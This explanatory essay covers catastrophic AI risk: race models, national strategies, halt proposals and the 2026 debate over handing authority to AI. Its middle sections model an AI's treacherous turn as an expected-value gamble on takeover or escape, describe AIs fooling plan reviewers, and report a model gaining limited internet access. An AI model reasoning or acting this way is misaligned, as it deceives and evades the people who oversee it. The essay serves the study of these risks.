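Preventing any one condition would prevent the catastrophe. A safeguard that halved the chance of one condition without changing the others would halve the whole risk. Barrett and Baum put no numbers on the conditions because they considered them too uncertain. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes analyses of catastrophic AI risk in general as hard to use for prioritizing safeguards.

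Every safeguard in the table has gaps. A review board in one country can't stop a project in another, and it may never hear of a secret one. Enhanced people might keep up with a slow takeoff but not with a fast one, whether the speed came from spare hardware, faster chips or better software. An AI can restrain other AI systems only if its designers built it for that job and it comes early enough to be stronger than they are.

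Having more projects also creates more chances for the conditions to occur together. If ten independent projects each had a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance that at least one did would be about 40%. Real projects aren't independent, because each one's caution depends partly on what it expects the others to do.

### How competition wears down caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of teams racing to build AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that the AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

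A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, losing to another team is as bad as a disaster. The higher µ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.

Suppose two teams, with µ and e both equal to 1, plan to be completely safe, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. If one team lowers its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by about one point. The extra danger matters to it only if it wins, which happens about half the time, so its expected loss is only about half a point. Both teams therefore lower their safety.

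Both teams keep cutting safety until it reaches 50%. At that level, winning is worth only half as much as before, so a further cut would lose a team at least as much as it gained. The chance of disaster is 50%, and each team has a 25% chance of building a safe AI, instead of the 50% it would have had if both had stayed completely safe.

The table shows the chance of disaster in other cases, still with e equal to 1.

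| Teams | µ | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, both more teams and more information make a disaster more likely. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. When all teams have full information, the leader's caution depends on the size of its lead. If e is 1, a leader 0.3 ahead of the next team chooses a safety level of 0.3, and a team tied for first takes no precautions at all. This result is uncomfortable because Anthropic and OpenAI were tied for first place in October 2026.

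Less enmity greatly reduces the risk. If e falls from 1 to 0.5 in the first row, the risk drops from 50% to zero when teams know nothing, and from 67% to 42% when they know everything. Merging teams usually reduces the risk too, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, the winner among many teams is probably strong enough that it doesn't need to take risks.

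The percentages aren't forecasts, because Armstrong and colleagues left out customers, courts and regulators, who can punish carelessness long before a disaster, and assumed that safety work always slows a team down. They also point out that using secrecy to reduce the risk makes rivals trust each other less, and so makes an agreement harder to reach.

### Beliefs about takeoff and the choices they lead to

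A government will think it is in such a race only if it expects AI to become extremely powerful. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, sorts experts' published views into three groups.

| Doctrine | Expected progress | Expected result | Natural choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Very fast once AI automates AI research | The first to build superintelligence controls it and can overpower everyone else | Get there first |
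| Extinction | Equally fast | People lose control of it | Slow down or stop |
| Replacement | Usually slower | AI takes over much human work, but states and economies survive | Compete as in other industries |

People who expect dominance and people who expect extinction mostly agree about how fast a takeoff would be, but disagree about whether anyone will know how to control a superintelligence in time. A government that had expected ordinary competition could therefore change its policy after seeing evidence of a fast takeoff, but that evidence wouldn't show whether to race or to stop.

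The groups overlap. Amadori and colleagues note that Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expect dramatic progress but have written essays in which today's economic and political order largely survives. Many people who expect dominance also see a serious chance of extinction.

The disagreement could itself be dangerous. A country that expected the winner to dominate might take extreme measures to stop a rival's project. If the rival thought it was only building a profitable industry, it would see those measures as unprovoked aggression.

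### Racing for dominance

The argument for racing is that if the first country with superintelligence will be able to overpower all the others, and somebody is going to build it, a democracy should build it first. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from a policy team at MIRI, grants that a single national project could apply safeguards centrally and make it harder for dangerous systems to spread.

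*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes for the sake of argument that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and that governments know this. It argues that a race to build it would then defeat its own purpose in three ways.

Trying to build superintelligence first could start a war, because a rival would see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centres or chip factories. Secrecy wouldn't solve this. A rival whose spies get in can steal enough to keep up, but keeping them out gives it more reason to attack.

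A race would also make it harder to keep control of the AI. A superintelligence would probably have to improve extremely quickly to overpower every army and every other AI system, which would leave less time to develop ways of controlling it. Even if a country raced to protect democracy and its project succeeded, the few people in charge of the project could overthrow their own government and end democracy there.

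Governments might race even if they understood all this. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it will build one. Inspections that cut the chance of China building one from 20% to 5% would change its decision.

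Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and illustrate it with a small game. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table swaps those last two numbers, but their argument works only with the values given here.) Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better whenever p is above one in nine. Inspections could therefore miss a lot and still give each country enough confidence to hold back.

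But this depends on valuing winning alone at 2. A government confident that it could control a superintelligence might value winning alone at 12, and would then do better by racing whatever its rival did. Katzke and Futerman would reply that anyone who expects AI to be so decisive has good reason to doubt that confidence. The reply is strong on the risk of war, since a rival would fear the project whether or not it was under control. It is weaker on the risk of losing control, because they take no position on how likely that is.

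### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that leaders in a race would accept enormous risks. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton said that any chance above three in a million of igniting the atmosphere would be too high. In an AI race, officials might accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control, over 30,000 times Compton's limit, because they thought falling behind would be worse.

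Hendrycks and colleagues want states to deter such projects by threatening to disable them. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A rival's superintelligence would endanger other states whether or not the rival kept control of it, so they would have reason to stop it. They could begin by spying on the developer, then secretly corrupt its training runs, then openly attack its power supply or cooling systems with malicious software. The last steps would be to fire missiles at data centres and threaten other targets.

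This approach is attractive mainly because it requires neither trust nor a treaty. It relies on attack being easier than defence, which seems right for now. Nobody can reliably protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and building one underground could take three to five times as long. Even then, an employee could let the attackers in.

However, MIRI's team doubts that the standoff would be stable. For it to hold, AI companies would need security that keeps out terrorists but not foreign intelligence services. States can watch each other's projects fairly easily while training needs many thousands of chips, but it may not always need that many.

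It would also be hard to know when to act. Satellite images can show a new data centre, but not whether AI is speeding up research inside it. Even METR, working inside Anthropic, could only estimate the speed-up within a wide range. A foreign government deciding whether to attack would have much worse evidence.

Secret sabotage can also be mistaken for an accident. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often go wrong by themselves, which makes an attack easy to hide. But an attack won't deter a developer who thinks it was bad luck, and a developer may retaliate against a rival for a failure the rival didn't cause.

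Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could reduce these dangers by telling each other in advance how they would respond to a threatening project, and by building data centres far from cities. They also suggest using AI inspectors, which could check a site's code and report only whether it was following the rules, without revealing its secrets. They don't want the standoff to last for decades, and see it partly as a reason for states to accept inspections.

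### Slowing down by agreement

Armed forces want the same abilities that would trigger a voluntary halt, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect each side to suspect the other of continuing in secret. MIRI's team agrees that promises wouldn't be enough. It wants governments to first build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technology to monitor AI chips and stop dangerous work. Governments could then use it to halt the most advanced AI development until researchers had good reason to think it safe to continue, which might take decades.

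The team rated the risks of this plan and three alternatives.

| Option | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch, then halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, much as in 2025 | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These judgements come from people who favour a halt, and they assume that the halt works. The team concedes that a halt would be difficult to set up, would delay the benefits of AI, and wouldn't by itself settle what should happen afterwards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar treaty that would let people keep using existing AI. Any halt would also have to limit chip production, or developers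 would have a large hardware overhang when it ended.

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group published a more detailed plan, announced in a post titled *AI 2040*. Like *AI 2027*, the plan is a scenario, but it describes what the group recommends instead of what it expects. In it, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains how this "Plan A" would work. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because only a few companies can make them. They trace existing chips through sales records and move them to licensed data centres that both sides can inspect. They set a limit on how capable AI may become and raise it for everyone at the same time. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the greatest human geniuses and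 use those systems, under heavy guard, to work out how to make a superintelligence safe.

This would hardly feel like a pause. In the scenario, the economy sometimes more than doubles in a year, and 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* says only 8% of Americans still have paid work by the mid-2030s.

The plan limits the length of the delay because agreements break down. For example, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026. The planners also expect to miss about 1.5% of existing chips, which China or the United States could use for a secret project. They estimate that such a project would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion.

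That estimate looks optimistic. If software became three times as efficient every year, as several estimates suggest it recently has, the hidden 1.5% could do the work of all the original chips in less than four years. The plan therefore depends on software progress slowing greatly. But Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. A secret project could then use everyone else's discoveries, as one reader of the announcement objected. Another worried that people could use published methods to make existing open-weight models dangerous.

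Openness would at least let each side check what the other was doing. In the race model, more information makes competitors less careful, but that result assumes they can't make an agreement. Plan A is meant to remove the reason for being less careful before it reveals how capable everyone is. If the agreement later failed, the information would still be public, and competitors would resume the race knowing more about each other.

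*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects instead that Plan A has no procedure for the two countries to make decisions together. The plan describes in detail how they would watch each other's chips, and how each could destroy the other's if it were willing to lose its own. But if American experts thought it was safe to raise the limit and Chinese experts disagreed, inspections could confirm that both sides had obeyed the current limit but couldn't settle whether to raise it.

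Even the most detailed plan for cooperation relies on the parties' threat to destroy each other's chips if cooperation fails. That threat closely resembles Hendrycks's proposal, and he complained under the announcement that the group hadn't credited him.

Kokotajlo's group thinks China would plausibly agree, since it shares many of the same fears and would do better with an enforced tie than by losing. But a tie would require the United States to give up its lead. An American president would need to believe the lead was worth less than it seemed, as Katzke and Futerman argue.

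### What companies and governments did in 2026

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had promised since 2023 to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. On 24 February 2026 it adopted a new policy without that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders thought the company had broken its promise, and some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything.

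The race model partly supports the executive. In the two-team example, if one team returns to complete safety while its rival stays at 50% safety, the careful team's chance of winning falls from 50% to 12.5%, but the overall risk of disaster falls only from 50% to about 44%.

But a rival that believed the pledge would have less need to skimp on safety. It would do best to raise its safety to about 82%, which would reduce the risk of disaster to about 12%. The careful team would then win a third of the time, and always safely, so it would do better than in the race. A pledge that a company can withdraw when competition gets tough gives rivals little reason to respond this way.

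Amodei became more willing to support a slowdown that applied to everyone. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he had called substantially slowing AI untenable because authoritarian countries would continue. In June he wrote that governments should have the legal power to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), and in September he called for a slowdown. This is consistent with the decision in February, since a rule that binds every company doesn't put the careful ones at a disadvantage. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to protect its own position.

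OpenAI stopped some of its work twice. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet. The company wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now trains such models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The September pause shows that a company can stop for eleven days in a close race. It is weak evidence that one could stop for a year, because rivals could do much more in that time.

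Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, also agreed with the White House to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters. The auditors would do some of the work of Barrett and Baum's review boards, but the agreement is voluntary and covers only American companies.

Talks between the United States and China have moved more slowly. After a summit in September, the US announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing incidents, Axios reported. In November Donald Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed in Shenzhen on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included that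 agreement.

The incident channel could make a standoff based on sabotage less dangerous, because a government could ask whether a failure at a data centre was an accident before treating it as an attack. Plan A would require far more, because each country would have to tell the other where its chips were and let foreign inspectors into its data centres. Neither government announced either step after the two meetings.

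## What the holder of a decisive advantage would choose

Without an agreement that limits everyone, one AI or one group of people might get far enough ahead to dominate the rest. The holder of such a lead would still have to decide whether to use it. Bostrom argues that an AI would have fewer reasons than a government to hold back.

### When an AI would stop cooperating

The treacherous turn is easiest to understand as a gamble. An AI with its own goals can keep cooperating with people, or it can try to take over, which succeeds with probability p. It does better by trying if:

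p × (value of success) + (1 − p) × (value of failure) > value of continued cooperation

Suppose the AI values success at 100, failure at 0 and cooperation at 60. It will act only if p, its probability of success, is above 0.6. If people give it more of what it wants, so that cooperation is worth 90, p must be above 0.9. The table adds two less reassuring cases.

| Situation | Success | Failure | Cooperation | AI acts if p is above |
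|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation is fairly good for the AI | 100 | 0 | 60 | 60% |
| Cooperation gives it nearly everything it wants | 100 | 0 | 90 | 90% |
| People plan to replace it with an AI that has other goals | 100 | 0 | 10 | 10% |
| People punish failure only mildly | 100 | 40 | 60 | 33% |

An AI might turn on people only if it had at least a 60% chance of success. While its chance is 50%, it behaves just as well as an AI that would never turn on anyone. If it then gains access to more computers and its chance rises to 70%, it turns on them, although its goals haven't changed. Years of good behaviour are therefore weak evidence about what an AI would do with a decisive advantage.

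Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* lists fear of rival AIs among several things that move the threshold. Suppose there is an even chance that a rival will take over while the first AI cooperates, leaving it with nothing. Cooperation is then worth 30 instead of 60, so the AI acts if p is above 30%. In one of Sotala's scenarios, many fairly weak AI systems reason like this and attack despite poor odds, and some do catastrophic damage before people contain them. Sotala adds that such disasters could make it harder for governments to plan and cooperate, so the next AI to escape might do even more harm.

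The AI might also want something less than domination, such as getting out of its developer's reach and protecting itself against stronger systems. If it values escape at 80 and has an 80% chance of succeeding, trying to escape is worth 64, slightly more than cooperating. The same AI would not attempt a takeover with a 30% chance of success. The first AI to turn on its developers might therefore do so long before any AI could rule the world.

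This reasoning assumes that the AI cares about the state of the world, can rank every outcome on one scale, and wants something that people would refuse to give it. A system that cared about keeping its word might rank cooperation above a successful takeover, so it would not attempt one however high p was. A system whose goals were easy to satisfy would also have little reason to try, since people could give it nearly everything it wanted. Real systems may not have stable goals, and might behave well in one setting and badly in another. The formula doesn't show how likely training is to produce each kind of system.

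### The American atomic monopoly

The standard example of a country that didn't press such an advantage is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had atomic bombs. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a retelling of Bostrom's chapter on decisive advantages, describes two ways the United States could have tried to make its lead permanent.

While it alone had nuclear weapons, the United States could have built up its arsenal and threatened the Soviet Union, then attacked if the threat failed. Von Neumann prominently supported preventive war, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, also supported it at times. The United States could instead have used its monopoly to create a world government that would stop anyone else from building a bomb.

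The United States tried a mild version of the second approach in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international agency under the United Nations would have controlled nuclear technology. The permanent members of the Security Council would have given up their veto on nuclear matters, so none of them could have blocked its own punishment for breaking the rules. But Stalin saw that America's allies could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its friends. The plan collapsed, and by 1949 the Soviet Union had its own bomb.

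American leaders may not have been showing restraint. One reader of Katja Grace's guide to the same chapter doubted that the United States could have won. The Soviet Union had recovered after the Germans took much of its territory and most of its industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities might only have driven Stalin to seize the rest of Europe. If American leaders held back partly because they expected to fail, their example is weak evidence of what people who expect to succeed would do.

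Grace added that no small group within the United States could have taken over the world. A president who ordered such an attack would have depended on officers, pilots and factory workers, and any of them might have refused. If a plot needs 100 people and each has a 2% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is 13%. If AI systems replace 90 of the 100, the chance that the plot stays secret rises to 82%. People who hold a decisive advantage through AI might therefore meet much less resistance from their own side than Truman would have.

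### Why an AI might show less restraint

Bostrom's first reason is that people dislike large gambles. Most would not bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and few governments would risk their whole territory to gain another tenth.

Suppose a government has 60 units of some resource and could gamble them on an even chance of ending up with 150 or nothing. The gamble is worth 75 units on average, so an AI that wanted as many units as possible would take it. A government that cared about the square root of what it had would decline, because the square root of 60 is about 7.7, while the gamble would give an average square root of about 6.1. The difference between them would be greater if the AI wanted to use resources throughout the reachable universe, since anything people could offer it on Earth would be tiny by comparison.

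But developers don't have to build an AI that wants as many units as possible. An AI that learned its values from people might share their caution, and even a bold AI would wait if waiting improved its chances.

Bostrom also expects an AI to be more united than a human organisation. If 60% of a country support a revolution, some of them may later turn against the others, and everyone who joins has to consider this risk. A single AI has no factions. However, an AI that ran as thousands of copies would have to be sure that all of them still shared its goals, particularly after it had changed some of them. People hesitate to trust an AI because they can't be sure it shares their goals, and an AI might hesitate to improve itself for the same reason.

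The last reason is the terrible loss of life from an American first strike, which might have destroyed 20 Soviet cities. An AI might disarm every other country without killing anyone. That would remove an obstacle for people as well as for the AI, so a government with such an AI might do what Truman's government would not. *Superintelligent takeover* suggests that the public might not object to an all-powerful AI, because people seem relaxed about digital monopolies. That is weak evidence, since people can stop using a search engine but could not leave the territory of a world government.

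### Choices that would be hard to undo

Once a singleton existed, no outside power could correct its mistakes, so the effects of choices made while building it might last as long as civilisation does. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* identifies four such choices: the AI's goals, its decision theory, its standards of evidence, and whether people must approve its plan.

A fixed list of goals would preserve the moral errors of the people who wrote it. A list written by Europeans in 1700 would probably have allowed slavery. Bostrom therefore considers indirect approaches, such as Yudkowsky's proposal that the AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and act on the wishes they would share. The AI's builders would not have to settle every moral question, but they would have to decide whose wishes count and what should happen where those wishes still conflict.

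The builders would also have to decide whether to reward themselves. If the world economy grew a thousandfold, they could keep 90% of its output and still leave the rest of humanity 100 times what the whole world produces today. They could be generous at little cost to themselves, but everyone else would permanently depend on that generosity.

A decision theory is a rule for choosing between actions. Suppose two copies of an AI each have to decide whether to share a resource or seize it, and can't communicate. Each gets 3 points if both share and 1 if both seize. If only one seizes, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An AI that considers only what its choice causes will seize, because that gets it more points whatever the other copy does, so both end up with 1. If instead it treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do, it will share, and both get 3.

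The AI's standards of evidence include the probability it gives a claim before it has any data. Suppose it starts with a one in a million chance that insects can suffer. Six independent pieces of evidence, each ten times as likely if insects suffer as if they don't, would bring it to roughly even odds. If it had started at zero, no amount of evidence could change its mind.

Bostrom doesn't think the builders need to get all of this exactly right, because a superintelligence that was roughly right could find and repair many of its own faults. It would have no reason to repair bad goals, since by its own standards nothing would be wrong with them.

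The main argument for ratification is that it lets people see what the AI intends to do and veto it. Suppose 20% of possible plans are disastrous, and reviewers catch three-quarters of those while wrongly rejecting a tenth of the good ones. About 6% of the plans they approve would then be disastrous. But if the AI could submit a new disastrous plan after each rejection, it would have a 76% chance of getting one through within five attempts. It could also write its plans to appeal to the reviewers, who would struggle to judge a plan far beyond their understanding.

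Somebody also has to choose the reviewers. The Baruch Plan for controlling uranium failed over voting rights, and voting rights over the permanent future of the world would be harder to agree on.

### One authority or many

The case for a singleton is that it could stop wars and races and prevent any small group from building a weapon that kills everyone. It could still be as unobtrusive as the one Bostrom describes. One reader of Grace's guide suggested it might forbid murder, torture and the destruction of society. If it discovered a secret project to build a dangerous AI, it could disable the project's computers without attacking anyone.

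Another reader thought a singleton could be useful even if all it did was stop competition from eliminating everything that doesn't help its owner compete, possibly including happiness. Christiano disagreed with this picture of the future and thought a singleton with such limited powers would not be very important.

The main alternative is a large number of AI systems and people who keep each other in check. At Stanford in 2007, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro proposed a constitution that all of them would follow. People would be too slow to watch the AI systems, so the AI systems would watch each other, and each would have an interest in stopping any that broke the law. But the AI systems might agree among themselves to change the constitution at people's expense. The proposal also needs a rough balance of power, because the other members couldn't enforce the law against one that was stronger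 than all of them together.

Whether to form a singleton depends on how quickly dangers accumulate. Suppose a singleton would last forever, with a 70% chance of being good and a 30% chance of being terrible. If a world with many authorities runs a 10% risk of an irreversible disaster each century, it has only a 66% chance of surviving four centuries and a 35% chance of surviving ten. If the risk is 1% a century, that world has a 90% chance of surviving ten centuries. These numbers are invented, but they show why people who expect many dangerous technologies tend to favour a singleton. Those who doubt that anyone could build a good one prefer to wait, because a world with many authorities could still form a singleton later, while people could not dissolve a bad one.

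### The dispute of November 2026

In the autumn of 2026, people at the leading AI companies began to argue in public about whether humanity should give AI this kind of authority. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience in October that the industry had reached a "silent consensus" that machines would replace people as the driving force of society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes Ball as saying that people agree on this because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable," not because they think it is good. Ball urged the audience to reject the consensus.

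*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) attacks what people in San Francisco call "handoverism", the view that humanity should survive but let AI direct its future. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not the outcome he preferred, but he saw no other option once superintelligence existed. Teslo objects that most of humanity has never consented to this, and that democracy would mean little in such a world.

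The essay also quotes Alexander's argument for a handover. If people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he wrote, "I'd rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". Teslo asks how anyone could establish that an AI was fully aligned. The treacherous turn strengthens this objection, because a misaligned AI waiting for a better chance would try to pass every test.

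On 25 November, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). An old Anthropic slide that came out in a court case described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box."

Mills also collected earlier remarks by Amodei. In February, Amodei said "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he suggested, as one possible future, an economy in which AI systems decide what to reward people for. But he also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions.

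Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, had written that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future", both without naming Anthropic.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to "surrender human free will". He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). He distinguished letting AI govern from letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also wanted people to keep supervising AI that builds more powerful AI. He complained that rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and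 free will*). Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with that criticism, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

Outside observers disagreed about whether to believe Amodei. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the reply consistent with all of Amodei's other public statements and considered Axios's framing uncharitable. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought that readers could reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders had been much more explicit. The quotations in the Axios article show that Amodei wants AI to make many important decisions, but not that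 he wants it to rule.

Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects instead that Amodei and his rivals are all building machines to replace people, and that "No one voted for this, nor would they if given the chance." On this view, companies have already made the most important choice without asking for approval, whatever their leaders think about who should govern afterwards.

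Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is clear for a single car. It is less clear when AI handles a country's benefits, policing, budget forecasts and military planning, since each is a task but together they amount to much of what a government does. In one of Sotala's examples, an AI officially only advises a company, but it has never been wrong and nobody will risk their job by ignoring it. Each task people hand over may also raise an AI's chance of success if it ever turned on them, without making cooperation more valuable to it. A more useful test might be whether people could still take the task back.

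On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a way to keep that ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits would loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). Altman and Brockman argue for limits even on a perfectly aligned AI, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future, and that every leading developer should be willing to promise the same.

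Alexander would presumably answer that a perfectly aligned AI would use its power well, so people would lose little by giving up control. Teslo thinks people would lose the right to direct their own future, even if the AI made only good decisions. The two sides value self-government differently, so better evidence about alignment can't settle their disagreement.

Mowshowitz thinks no company has a workable plan for building superintelligence and keeping people in charge of it, so he sees not building it as the only good way to avoid a handover. The computer scientist Boaz Barak is more hopeful. He wants well-aligned AI systems to monitor the others and stay ahead of them, while people use similar methods to keep control of both. But he expects people to lose control quickly on the current path. His approach would also need a cap on the speed of progress, and he doesn't know how to set one.
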